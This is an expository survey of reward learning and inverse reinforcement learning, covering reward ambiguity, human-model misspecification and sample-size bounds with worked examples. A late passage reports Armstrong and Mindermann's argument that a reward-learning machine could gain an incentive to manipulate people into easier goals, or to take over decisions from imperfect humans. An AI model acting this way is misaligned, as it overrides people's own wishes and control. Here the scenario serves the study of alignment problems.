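| Action | Office reward | Trip reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Travel to the office | 0 | 9 |
| Stay at the office | 1 | 0 |
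| Travel home | 0 | −10 |

Under the office reward, the commuter likes being at the office. Under the trip reward, the commuter enjoys the journey there, hates the journey back and gets nothing from the office itself. Under both rewards, going to the office and staying there is worth 9 from home, and a round trip is worth nothing. In the trip reward's case, this is because the 10 lost on the way home is discounted to 9, which cancels the 9 gained on the way there. Under either reward, travelling from home is worth 0.9 more than staying there, and staying at the office is worth 1.9 more than leaving. A Boltzmann-rational commuter with $\beta = 1$ therefore sets out 71% of the time and, once there, stays 87% of the time, whichever reward is true.

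A separate kind of ambiguity arises when an action can lead to several next states. Skalse and Abate call two rewards equivalent up to redistribution if, for every state and action,

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}[R_1(s,a,s')] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}[R_2(s,a,s')].$$

Suppose a bus comes early half the time and late half the time, and a ride is worth 5 on average. That average fits both a passenger who values every ride at 5 and one who values early buses at 1,000 and late ones at −990, or the reverse. The reward for transitions that never occur can take any value. Earlier analyses did not capture this ambiguity because they let the reward depend only on the state, or on the state and action.

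### What each human model reveals

Skalse and Abate, building on a 2023 paper by Skalse and other co-authors, work out exactly how much can be learned about the reward from a person's behaviour when each standard human model is true. Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy behaviour both determine the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution. Neither of these changes to the reward affects the policy order, the ranking of all policies by expected total reward. Unlimited data from a person who behaves in either way is therefore enough to rank all policies correctly, as long as the environment stays the same.

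Optimal behaviour reveals less. Even if the person takes every action that ties for best, a reward $R$ fits whenever some choice of state values $\psi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{s'}[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\psi(s')] \le \psi(s),$$

with equality exactly for the actions the person takes. The other actions may fall short by any amount. Someone who always picks tea over coffee and water gives no hint about whether coffee or water comes second. This doesn't matter to a machine that can always serve tea, but it does to one that sometimes has to settle for less than the best policy. Apart from the trivial case of one state and two actions, there are always rewards that share their best policies and disagree about the rest of the order.

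These results weaken the case that ambiguity is the main problem, because they show that it does no harm in the environment where the learner observed the person, if the human model is right. A machine there can outperform the person. The noisy commuter fails to set out 29% of the time, while a machine optimising either the office reward or the trip reward would always go. So if the only aim is to remove the person's mistakes in a familiar setting, the hard part is knowing how the person errs, as Christiano argues.

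van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, make the same point constructively. They take a person who fits the maximum causal entropy model and use the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward. If the commuter fits that model and sets out 71% of the time, setting out gets $\ln 0.71 = -0.34$ and staying at home gets $\ln 0.29 = -1.24$. This reward reproduces the behaviour exactly, and it gives the right difference in value between any two policies, in units set by the person's noise. An analyst can therefore compare policies without ever finding the true reward.

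But we learn almost nothing about what the commuter wants from this "habit reward", because it only restates what the commuter does. The exponentials of the log-probabilities add up to 1 in every state, so the soft value of every state is zero and the future never affects the choice. A person who had this reward would keep choosing the same actions with the same frequencies wherever those actions led, whereas someone who wanted to be at the office would change course if the office moved.

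Economists usually select a single reward by convention, fixing the value of one reference action in each state. Van der Laan and colleagues note that knowledge of the setting can guide this convention, for example when it is reasonable to give an outside option a reward of zero. But an analyst can't check the convention against the data. If the analyst assigns zero to both ways of ending up at home, the commuter's choices yield the office reward. If the analyst instead assigns zero to staying put, which sounds just as natural, the same choices yield the trip reward.

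The convention matters once a machine can change the commuter's circumstances. Suppose the machine can decide whether the office closes after each step and sends everyone home, and the rewards in the table depend only on the action, whatever it leads to. For a commuter who starts at the office, the office reward makes an office that stays open worth 10 and one that closes worth about 5.3. Under the trip reward, the open office is worth 0 and the closing one about 42.6, because the commuter keeps repeating the trip.

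### How a small change can undo everything

To say how wrong a reward can be in a new environment, we need a measure of the difference between rewards that reflects how they rank policies. Simple subtraction doesn't do this. Multiplying a reward by 100 changes its values greatly but preserves the ranking. The ranking can also reverse when the values barely change, as when a tiny reward's sign is flipped. Skalse and Abate's STARC distance (for "standardised reward comparison") first removes whatever shaping and redistribution can change, then scales both rewards to the same length and takes half the straight-line distance between them. The distance is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically in a given environment and 1 when their rankings are opposite. A small distance also guarantees that optimising one reward loses little under the other, relative to the full range of what policies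 can achieve.

In the original environment, the rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational person are all at distance 0 from each other. Skalse and Abate prove that if the transition dynamics change, even in a single state, the distance between fitting rewards can reach 1 in the new environment. The same happens if the discount factor changes, provided actions have some effect on what happens next. These theorems cover all three standard human models and every possible observed behaviour, so a different data set would not help. The learner also cannot be sure of finding even the best policies after the change. These results are the best evidence that ambiguity is the main problem, because they do not depend on a mistake in the human model.

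The commuter example shows why a tiny change in the discount factor is enough. Suppose the office's potential rises from 10 to 200. Travelling there now gives a reward of 180, each step spent staying there gives −19, and travelling home gives −200. The commuter's choices are unchanged at $\gamma = 0.9$, but at $\gamma = 0.91$ the added rewards no longer cancel, and the best policy is to stay at home, or to go home at once if already at the office. This is the reverse of the best policy under the office reward, and the STARC distance between the two rewards is about 0.83. A potential of −1,000 fits the original choices as well as one of 1,000 does, yet at 0.91 the distance between those two rewards is above 0.99. Shaping moves reward between earlier and later steps at a rate set by the old discount factor, so any mismatch leaves a remainder proportional to the potential. Since the potential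 can be arbitrarily large, the remainder can outweigh everything the person cares about.

A change in dynamics has a similar effect on the bus passenger. If 51% of buses now come early, a ride is worth 24.9 to someone who values early buses at 1,000 and late ones at −990, and −14.9 to someone with those two values swapped. If walking is worth 0, the first person should take the bus and the second should walk.

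Skalse and Abate give an example in which two indistinguishable rewards favour opposite actions once the environment changes. An agent that tries to move right on a slippery grid lands directly to the right or on one of the two right-hand diagonals, each with probability 1/3. One reward gives 1 for each of these outcomes. Another could give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. Both rewards reverse these signs for leftward moves, so they are indistinguishable on the slippery grid. If the grid is no longer slippery, only straight moves occur, and the first reward favours going right while the second favours going left.

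How much this matters depends on how often a machine works under changed conditions. It probably does so often, since, as Hong and colleagues explain, this is usually why people infer a reward. The discount factor is a more awkward case because, as Skalse and Abate observe, researchers in reinforcement learning tend to pick it somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which value produced a given policy.

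### Why the theorems describe the worst case

The theorems show that a disastrous reward fits the data, but not that a learner would choose it. In the commuter example, the smaller the change in the discount factor, the more extreme the reward has to be. Reversing the best policy takes a potential above 100 at a discount factor of 0.91, and above 10,000 at 0.9001. Few people would believe that a commuter values one journey at thousands of times the benefit of being at work, or that a bus passenger is ecstatic about early buses and devastated by late ones. If a ride had to be worth between 0 and 10 whether the bus was early or late, the shift to 51% early buses could change its average value by at most 0.1.

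Skalse and Abate consider such restrictions themselves. If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution alone can no longer produce alternatives. If only one transition earns a reward, potential shaping can't either. They also sketch a probabilistic version, in which the true reward is probably simple and the learner looks for a simple one. These restrictions help only if the true reward belongs to the restricted set and the learner stays within it. Even then, some ambiguity can remain. For example, the trip reward depends only on the state and action, but optimizing it still leads to a bad decision about closing the office.

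Restrictions of this kind are assumptions about what people want, and behaviour in one environment can't confirm them. A defender of the ambiguity view can fairly object that these restrictions assume the information that reward learning was meant to supply. But assuming that values are not wildly lopsided is much weaker than assuming a full account of human psychology, and it rules out the most alarming examples.

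Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give a more measured account of what behaviour can reveal in a new environment. They study a different unknown, the AI system's world model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what. They assume that the system acts optimally, that observers can see the utility it obtains, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where they watch it.

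In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, and the outcome is either good (1) or bad (0). Blood pressure is favourable in 40% of patients. All of these patients do well on treatment 1, but only half do well on treatment 0. The system then moves to patients whose blood pressure a second drug always makes favourable. No one has observed how the remaining 60% would respond in that condition, so the system could believe anything about them. It may expect treatment 1 to succeed in anywhere from 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 in anywhere from 20% to 80%. The difference in favour of treatment 1 is therefore between −0.4 and 0.8. Before any observation, it could have been anywhere from −1 to 1, so observing behaviour narrows the range but doesn't determine which treatment the system will choose.

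Bellot and colleagues derive an exact criterion for when observers can rule out a decision. It is easier to meet when the conditions in the new environment were already common in the old one. For instance, if 95% of patients already had favourable blood pressure and their outcomes kept the same proportions, the unobserved 5% could not overturn the advantage of treatment 1. Ambiguity here shrinks as the environments become more alike, whereas in Skalse and Abate's theorems it jumps to the maximum. Part of the reason is that Bellot and colleagues keep utility between 0 and 1, which limits the effect of rare or unseen cases. Their result also gives the ambiguity view some support of a different kind, because behaviour can leave a system's future choices open even when its goal is known.

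### Watching the person in more than one environment

If a person's behaviour in one environment is consistent with too many rewards, the learner can observe the person in several. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that this can reduce the ambiguity when the person fits the maximum causal entropy model and the reward depends on the state and action. In 2023, Metelli and colleagues extended these results to environments with constraints and to other kinds of bonus for randomness, and analysed how many samples the learner needs.

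The method works because rewards that are equivalent in one environment usually predict different behavior in another. Suppose we watch the Boltzmann-rational commuter again at an office that closes after each step. The commuter now sets out 62% of the time under the office reward and 99% of the time under the trip reward. Together with the original observations, these determine the reward up to a constant added to every reward, which changes no ranking. Observing the person under two discount factors can help in the same way, although an experimenter can't easily set how much someone cares about the future. Van der Laan and colleagues treat the discount factor as known, because identifying it from choices takes further assumptions or other sources of information.

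Records from a well-chosen second environment can therefore reduce ambiguity without a better human model. However, the new environments have to include the transitions that will matter later. If a transition occurs in none of them, its reward may remain ambiguous.

The more serious objection is that the remedy relies on the human model being right in every environment. Suppose the commuter acts out of habit and sets out 71% of the time whether or not the office closes. A learner that assumes the maximum causal entropy model has to find a reward under which the change makes no difference. Up to a constant, the only reward of this kind that fits both sets of observations is the habit reward, so the learner infers that the commuter values setting out for its own sake. The commuter may instead want to be at the office and not have noticed the new closing time. A reward for being at the office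 was still a candidate after the first environment, but the second eliminates it and leaves only the wrong reward.

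## The case that the two problems cannot be separated

The learner that watched the commuter in two environments had a false human model, and better data made it certain of the wrong reward. Its designer could drop the false assumption and have the learner infer both how the commuter acts and what the commuter wants, but this may only replace the wrong human model with an ambiguous reward. If so, the two are forms of a single problem, and which one a learner faces depends partly on how its designer set it up.

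### When the default pull is unknown

With B ticked as the default, the person in the earlier example picks A 38% of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of −0.5. Suppose the learner now treats the pull $d$ as a second unknown. All it can learn from these choices is that

$$(v_A - v_B) + d = -0.5.$$

Every pair of numbers that sums to −0.5 fits equally well. These pairs include the true one, $(1, -1.5)$, and $(-0.5, 0)$, which the learner that ignored the default inferred. They also include $(-2, 1.5)$, which would mean that the person strongly prefers B but something pushes them towards A. The learner no longer assumes anything false, but it can't tell which option the person prefers, however many choices it sees.

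A Bayesian learner will still produce an estimate, which depends on how large a pull it considers plausible. Suppose its initial beliefs about the value difference and the pull follow separate bell curves, both centred on 0, and the curve for the value difference has a standard deviation of 1. After unlimited choices, it believes the following.

| Initial standard deviation of the pull | Estimate of $v_A - v_B$ | Remaining standard deviation | Probability that A is better |
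|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | −0.40 | 0.45 | 19% |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.71 | 36% |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 48% |

A learner that assumes there is no pull becomes certain of the wrong answer, which is pure misspecification. One that allows for almost any pull ends up with nearly the same beliefs it started with, so its problem is almost entirely ambiguity. The learners in the rows between have some of both problems. Allowing for a wider range of pulls replaces false certainty with uncertainty, and observing more choices of the same kind can't reduce either.

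Adding choices made without the tick determines the value difference only under an assumption about the person. Without the tick, the person picks A 73% of the time, so the log-odds are 1. If nothing pulls the person when there is no tick, the value difference must be 1 and the tick's pull −1.5. But the person may also favour whichever option comes first on the page. If the learner allows for an unknown pull in every situation, each new situation adds one equation and one unknown, so the value difference stays undetermined.

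### Any goal can explain any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner is a human model that the learner has to discover, and it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The learner already knows the environment and the person's complete policy $\pi$, so more observations would not help. It has to infer the planner and the reward knowing only that $p(R) = \pi$.

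In this set-up, a policy picks one action in each state. But a state can include everything that has happened so far, so the results also cover people who learn from experience or whose choices look random.

Their first theorem is that for every policy $\pi$ and every reward $R$, there is a planner $p$ such that $p(R) = \pi$. To prove it, let $p$ be the planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever reward it receives. This planner fits the observed behaviour with every reward, so behaviour can't rule out any reward without an assumption about the planner.

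A machine can't avoid this problem by finding a policy that does tolerably well under every reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that no such policy exists. They measure a policy's regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best policy, when rewards lie between −1 and 1. For every policy, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest possible. In a single choice between two options, the largest regret is 2, which comes from taking an option worth −1 when the other is worth 1. A machine that always takes the same option risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin limits the worst case to 1, and no other rule does better, however long the machine has observed the person.

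This ambiguity is harder to remove than the kinds that arise when the human model is known. Observing the person in more environments can reduce those kinds, but it does not necessarily reveal the planner, because a planner that ignores the reward can reproduce the person's behaviour in any number of environments. Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of David Hume's point that no one can derive an "ought" from an "is" without further assumptions.

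### Why a preference for simplicity does not help

Machine learning has many "no free lunch" theorems like this one, and they usually have little effect in practice because learners prefer simple hypotheses. Any set of points lies on infinitely many curves, but a learner that favours smooth ones can still make good predictions. The paper's main result is that, by a standard measure of simplicity, explanations in which a person wants nothing and just happens to act as they do are among the simplest available, even though they seem contrived. A preference for simplicity therefore does not rule them out.

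The measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Adding a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward turns any program for an explanation of the person into a program for $\pi$, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann build three "degenerate" explanations that are barely longer than that program. The last column applies them to the parent who left the queen where the child could take it.

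| Explanation | Reward | Planner | The parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Outputs $\pi$ and ignores the reward | Wants nothing and moves by reflex |
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest reward | Wanted to make exactly this move |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for whatever $\pi$ does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest reward | Made the move they least wanted to make |

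The rational planner in the table considers only the immediate reward, but one that looked further ahead would choose the same actions, because following $\pi$ already earns the maximum at every step. Each explanation adds only a few lines to a program for $\pi$, however complicated the person is. Formally, a constant $C$ bounds the length of each building step, and all three explanations are at most $4C$ longer than the program for $\pi$.

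A sensible explanation has to specify whether leaving the queen was a serious blunder, a slight one or no mistake, and do the same for every other move. The degenerate explanations don't need this detail, because in them the person either makes no mistakes or makes the same mistake everywhere. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the sensible explanation is longer than all three degenerate ones if adding this pattern of mistakes to a description of $\pi$ takes more than $5C$. They give informal reasons to expect that it does, but no proof.

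Another rival doesn't depend on that condition. Starting from the true planner and reward, reverse both. The new reward is $-R$, and the new planner, $-p$, flips the sign of any reward it receives and then plans as $p$ would. The two reversals cancel:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

If the parent wants to win but sometimes overlooks threats, their moves are also consistent with wanting to lose and systematically picking moves that seem good for winning. The program for this second explanation is longer by little more than two minus signs, but a machine that accepted it would help the parent lose.

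### How well the simplicity argument holds up

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the true planner and reward, and every other explanation is extremely long. Translating between two languages adds at most a fixed length, but that length can be arbitrarily large. They therefore state their results for "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition. Tailoring the language to the true explanation does little to solve the problem, because the designer must already know that explanation. A language in which "wants" and "overlooks" were short commands might favour sensible explanations more generally, but choosing it would amount to choosing a human model.

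The constant terms matter more than "about as simple" suggests. A common simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program. If the two minus signs add 20 bits, the true reward starts out about a million times as probable as its opposite. Since both predict the same behaviour, observing more behaviour never changes those odds, and the learner gets the right answer. But it does so only because of the choice of programming language, and a language in which minimising is shorter to write than maximising could make the opposite reward more probable. Constants do little to rule out the other degenerate explanations. If the true pattern of mistakes makes the sensible explanation 1,000 bits longer than a degenerate one, the odds against it are $2^{1000}$ to one.

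The weakest step is the claim that the pattern of mistakes adds so much length. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their argument would fail if there were a simple way to get from the behaviour to the pattern. There might be one. If people act by consulting goals and planning imperfectly, the shortest program for their behaviour may do the same. That program would already contain the true planner and reward, and the indifferent explanation would be the same program plus a statement that the person wants nothing. The sensible explanation then need not be much longer, and someone who could read the program might recover it.

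The paper's poker example shows what such reading would involve. Alice has a full house, which Bob can beat only with four tens. He is unlikely to have them, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money, in which case her program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, in which case her program estimates that chance from his confidence and calls if it is below one half. The two rewards are exact opposites. Someone reading the program could tell which version it was, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that. The parts of a brain have no labels, so an observer would have to decide what each of them represents before reading off Alice's goal.

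Complexity measures that also penalise slow programs make little difference. To choose a chess move, the rational planner in the table runs the program for the person's behaviour once for every legal move, because it compares the moves' rewards. The indifferent planner runs it only once, so its explanation keeps its advantage. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a planner that can read the reward's code could find the behaviour program inside it and run that directly. They also consider limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward, but this fails because each degenerate explanation has either a trivial planner or a trivial reward. Requiring both to be about equally complex would exclude these three explanations, but not mixtures that use one of them in some states and another elsewhere.

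### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

To choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour, a learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. By definition, no observation of the person's behaviour can support this assumption, because the competing explanations all predict the same observations.

They give the example of a contestant at a spelling bee who has to spell "normative", gets a letter wrong, curses, blushes and looks at the floor. Behaviour alone is consistent with the contestant having wanted all of this to happen. If the learner assumes that people show shame and regret when they fail to get what they want, it can conclude that the contestant wanted to spell the word correctly. The assumption has to be about how to interpret shame, because a machine that simply minimised shame might stop people from attempting anything difficult. With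 such an assumption, a preference for simplicity becomes useful again. For instance, it is simpler to suppose that most episodes of shame mean similar things than to interpret each one separately.

Attempts to learn people's biases from data make other normative assumptions, such as that people are nearly rational apart from noise. Learning from pairwise comparisons also requires normative assumptions, because a rater's choice is behaviour too, and explaining it requires a model of the planner that turns rewards into choices.

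People seem to do what the theorem rules out. Spectators at the spelling bee agree that the contestant made a mistake, and nobody wonders whether failing was the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this as an instance of their result, arguing that people must share normative assumptions because behaviour alone could not produce such agreement. The inference is sound as far as it goes, because spectators see only behaviour, and anything the contestant tells them afterwards is also behaviour.

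But the agreement also makes the theorem less discouraging for engineers, because a machine might acquire the shared assumptions by learning to reproduce people's judgements about one another. Those assumptions could still be wrong, since the spectators would agree just as readily if they all shared a false one.

The choice of assumption has further consequences if the machine can influence the person. Suppose people buy a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. They may now want it, or the advertisement may have overridden what they want, and their behaviour fits both accounts. A machine that gives even a small probability to the first account can have a reason to manipulate people. Imagine someone who, left alone, achieves a total of 10 by their original reward. The machine can steer them towards a very easy goal, which is worth 100 if it counts as what they really want and leaves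 them with 9.95 by their original reward. If the machine thinks there is a 1% chance that the new goal counts, the expected value of steering them is

$$0.01 \times 100 + 0.99 \times 9.95 = 10.85,$$

which is more than the 10 from leaving them alone. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with Pascal's wager, in which a large enough prize outweighs a small probability. They add that if the person isn't fully rational, the machine has a reason to take over even when it knows the true reward, because it could pursue that reward better than the person does.

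### The same difficulty in economics

Economists study a version of this problem in models of dynamic discrete choice. In these models, a person's choices depend on a reward and two unknown parts of the planner, which are a discount factor and beliefs about where each action leads. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) reviews research showing that choices don't reveal all three. Rawat and Rust credit this result to several earlier papers, including Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002).

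A small example shows how the three can stand in for one another. Each day a patient can take an unpleasant drug, at a cost of 1, that may bring relief the next day. Let $R$ be the value of relief, $q$ the probability the patient gives to the drug working and $\gamma$ the discount factor. A Boltzmann-rational patient with $\beta = 1$ who takes the drug 69% of the time has log-odds of 0.8, so

$$-1 + \gamma q R = 0.8, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \gamma q R = 1.8.$$

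The patient may be willing to wait and confident in the drug, with $\gamma = 0.9$, $q = 1$ and relief worth 2. Relief may instead be worth 4 to someone who gives the drug only an even chance of working, or to someone who fully trusts it but has a discount factor of 0.45. The sceptic might benefit from evidence about the drug, and the impatient person from a faster-acting drug. We cannot tell from the 69% which kind of help to offer.

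The general argument is that there are more unknowns than equations. For a commuter with two states and two actions, the choice probabilities supply two independent numbers. Rawat and Rust's formula gives 11 unknowns: a discount factor, two rewards and eight probabilities describing the commuter's beliefs. Only four of those eight are free, because the probabilities for each action in each state must add up to one. That still leaves seven unknowns and two equations.

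Economists often close the gap by taking the discount factor as known and assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Kang shows that even with both held fixed, choices still leave the reward ambiguous up to potential shaping. The two are therefore not entirely the same problem, because this ambiguity remains even if the learner models the planner correctly.

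Rational expectations is a strong assumption, and the person who walked to a closed café in Steinhardt and Evans's example violates it. In some settings, economists can avoid it by fixing the reward instead. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study in which Anderson and colleagues infer what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. The researchers could recover these beliefs because they assumed the server's reward was 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and restricted the form the beliefs could take. Assuming that the server only wants to win is reasonable for professionals, but it would be a mistake for a parent playing against a child.

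Weaker assumptions can sometimes separate a person's values from other influences on their choices. One is an exclusion restriction, which assumes that something affects one part of a model but not another. In the default example, suppose the tick changes the pull but not the values, and pulls equally hard towards whichever option has it. Moving the tick to A raises the log-odds of choosing A from −0.5 to 2.5, so the person picks A 92% of the time. The average of the two log-odds is 1, which is the true difference in value, and the pull is 1.5 in either direction. The learner has separated the values from the pull without a general theory of how the person decides. But if the person treats the tick as a recommendation, it changes what they think the options are worth, so the restriction is false even though the choice frequencies could be exactly the same. An exclusion restriction is therefore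 still a normative assumption, but a much more modest one than a complete planner.

Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention—Additive Random Utility Models*, show how much such assumptions can achieve. In their model, people are unsure what the options are worth and pay for information about them. The log-odds of choosing A over B are

$$\log\frac{w_A}{w_B} + \frac{v_A - v_B}{\lambda},$$

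where $\lambda$ is the cost of information and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the probabilities of choosing each option, averaged over all the values the person considered possible beforehand. The first term acts like the default pull. With $\lambda = 1$, a pull of −1.5 corresponds to someone who would choose B 82% of the time on average.

Kristensen and Zhu prove that, with enough variation in observable circumstances, an analyst can recover the systematic parts of the values and the information cost without knowing the person's prior beliefs. If people have no unobserved differences, the analyst can recover the prior beliefs too. If they do, the analyst must also assume that those beliefs are not too far from the truth. Kristensen and Zhu also cite a 2021 paper in which An and colleagues recover both preferences and possibly mistaken beliefs from choices over time, again with exclusion restrictions.

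These results don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, who allow any planner. Economists consider only planners of a particular form with some unknown parts, and the right observations can then separate what people want from how they choose. The separation is impossible only if the learner allows any account of human behaviour, which no practical system does. However, a learner that restricts the planners it considers may exclude the true one, which makes its human model wrong again. It also needs data in which the relevant circumstances vary, which everyday records may not provide. Denmark, for example, has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and Rawat and Rust note that the rate has varied too little for past records to show directly how buyers would respond to a lower one.

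## The case that limited data is the main problem in practice

In the arguments so far, the learner has a complete record of the person's behaviour, which no engineer has in practice. A robot may have only ten demonstrations to learn from, and a developer who wants to know how people compare thousands of answers may be able to pay for only a few judgements of each. With so little data, sampling error can be larger than the error from a wrong human model or an ambiguous reward.

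The number of unknowns matters as much as the number of labels. In the ticked-box example, 10,000 choices between A and B leave a standard error of 0.02. If a researcher spreads the same 10,000 choices over 1,000 unrelated pairs of this kind, each pair gets ten choices and its standard error is 0.65. A learner can share information between pairs, for instance by scoring every answer on a list of features, but it then has to estimate a weight for each feature.

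A small set of demonstrations often leaves gaps. Ten drives through a city miss most of its streets, so a learner can assign almost any reward to the unused ones. More drives can narrow the possible rewards, so this counts as finite-data error even though it looks like ambiguity.

Another practical argument is that engineers can buy more labels, and four times as many halve the sampling error. They can't buy a correct human model, and more data of the same kind doesn't reduce ambiguity, though buying a different kind sometimes does. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) combines records of choices with a separate sample of outcomes, which shows how well people fared in each state but not what they did. If the outcomes measure the true reward, they determine its average in every state and remove the ambiguity due to potential shaping.

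### How much data the theory asks for

Researchers who study sample sizes usually assume that the human model is right and then work out how much data a learner needs. Their choice to focus on data doesn't show that it is the larger problem. The theory is also recent. According to *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), the first upper bound on the number of samples needed to learn all the rewards that fit an expert's behaviour dates from 2021.

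Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, deal with ambiguity by not choosing a reward at all. Their learner estimates the whole set of rewards between −1 and 1 under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. The estimate is accurate to within $\varepsilon$ if every reward in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most $\varepsilon$ anywhere, and vice versa. Suppose a task has $S$ states, $K$ actions and $T$ steps, and the learner must reach this accuracy with probability $1-\delta$. On the hardest problems, any learner then needs a number of samples of the order of

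$$\frac{T^3 S K}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right).$$

Sampling every action equally often in every state and at every step achieves this, apart from logarithmic factors. For a task with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, an accuracy of 0.1 and a confidence of 99%, the exact lower bound is about 7 million samples. It falls to about 700,000 if the transition dynamics are the same at every step.

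In the main theorems, however, these samples are tests of where an action leads, not demonstrations, and the learner already knows the expert's policy. With a good simulator, such tests require only computing time. The theorems also assume that the expert is optimal, so the learner needs to know only whether the expert ever takes an action, not how often. The 7 million samples are therefore needed to learn the environment when the expert's policy and a correct model of the expert are already given, which is little evidence about whether ten demonstrations are too few.

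A learner with a fixed log can't run its own tests, and the log may have no data on where untried actions lead. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes a 2024 result by Lazzati and colleagues showing that the learner can then recover only a subset and a superset of the rewards that fit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the same approach without requiring an optimal expert.

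Restricting the reward is a standard way to reduce ambiguity, but it can also require far more data to do safely. Metelli and colleagues show that some common restrictions make the result extremely sensitive to small errors in the estimated dynamics. Suppose a driver chooses a road that leads to the beach 51% of the time and to the hills 49% of the time over a road that leads to each equally often. If the driver is optimal and the reward depends only on the destination, the driver must like the beach at least as much as the hills. But in a sample of 100 trips on the first road, there is a nearly 40% chance that fewer than half end at the beach, and the learner will then infer the opposite ranking. If the reward can also depend on the road, this reversal disappears, because a tiny bonus for the chosen road explains the driver's choice under either estimate.

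Van der Laan and colleagues assume the maximum causal entropy model instead of an optimal expert and derive confidence intervals for quantities such as the value of a new policy. The width of these intervals shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, even when flexible machine-learning methods estimate the person's policy and the dynamics. Such intervals are close to what a practitioner would want, provided the human model is right.

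### Which errors remain as data grows

Some recent bounds split the total error into parts, only some of which shrink with more data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* distinguishes two kinds of misspecification. Behavioural misspecification is the wrong human model discussed so far. Statistical misspecification means that the learner's formulas are too simple to represent what it has to estimate. For example, a commuter might fit the assumed human model perfectly while the learner describes the value of every trip as a straight-line function of distance.

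The method first estimates how likely the person is to take each action and then uses regression to work out the reward. Up to constants and logarithms, its error is at most

$$\frac{C}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_F + \sqrt{\frac{d_Q}{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_{\min}}}\sqrt{\frac{d_\pi}{n}}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of observed transitions, $d_Q$ and $d_\pi$ measure how flexible the formulas for values and for the policy are, and $C$ is larger when the data cover the relevant states and actions poorly. The terms with $n$ shrink as data accumulate, but $\varepsilon_F$, the error from formulas that are too simple for the values, does not. More flexible formulas can reduce $\varepsilon_F$, but they raise $d_Q$ and so require more data.

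The number $p_{\min}$ is the lowest probability with which the person takes any action. If it falls from 0.25 to 0.01, the last term grows fivefold, and the learner needs 25 times as much data to compensate. The closer people come to always taking the best action, the more data it takes to learn how they rank the rest. In the limit, they never take the other actions, and the problem becomes the ambiguity of the optimality model, which more data can't remove.

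The bound measures the distance to the reward that the assumed model implies, so behavioural misspecification does not appear in it.

Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, derive a similar split for pairwise comparisons. In their setting, the learner cannot see the full state of the world. A chat system, for example, sees what a user types but not the user's goals or mood. It has to infer the hidden state with a learned model of the world, which is slightly wrong. A person compares two courses of events, and the learner fits a Bradley–Terry model to the answers, using its own flawed beliefs about what happened in each. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the error in the reward is

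$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\rho\sqrt{N}} + \frac{T B\,\varepsilon_b}{\sqrt{\zeta}} + M\sqrt{\zeta}.$$

| Term | What it depends on | Effect of more labels |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical error | The number of reward weights $d$, the number of comparisons $N$, and $\rho$, the least information a comparison can carry | Four times as many labels halve it |
| Model mismatch | The length $T$ of each course of events, the size $B$ of its features, the average error $\varepsilon_b$ in the learner's beliefs, and $\zeta$ | No direct reduction |
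| Regularisation | The largest size $M$ allowed for the reward weights, and $\zeta$ | No direct reduction |

$\rho$ is the product $q(1-q)$ from the ticked-box example, for the most lopsided comparison the setting allows. The constant $\zeta$ lets the proof handle the weights of features that hardly differ between the compared courses of events. If a feature never differs between them, its weight can't be learned from any number of labels, so the regularisation term partly reflects ambiguity in the reward.

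Zolnouri and Cayci set $\zeta$ roughly in proportion to the belief error $\varepsilon_b$. The last two terms then shrink in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon_b}$, so halving them requires cutting the belief error to a quarter. The learner can reduce this error by studying more records of observations and actions, which need no labels. A developer who has reached this limit should therefore stop paying for comparisons and work on the model of the world.

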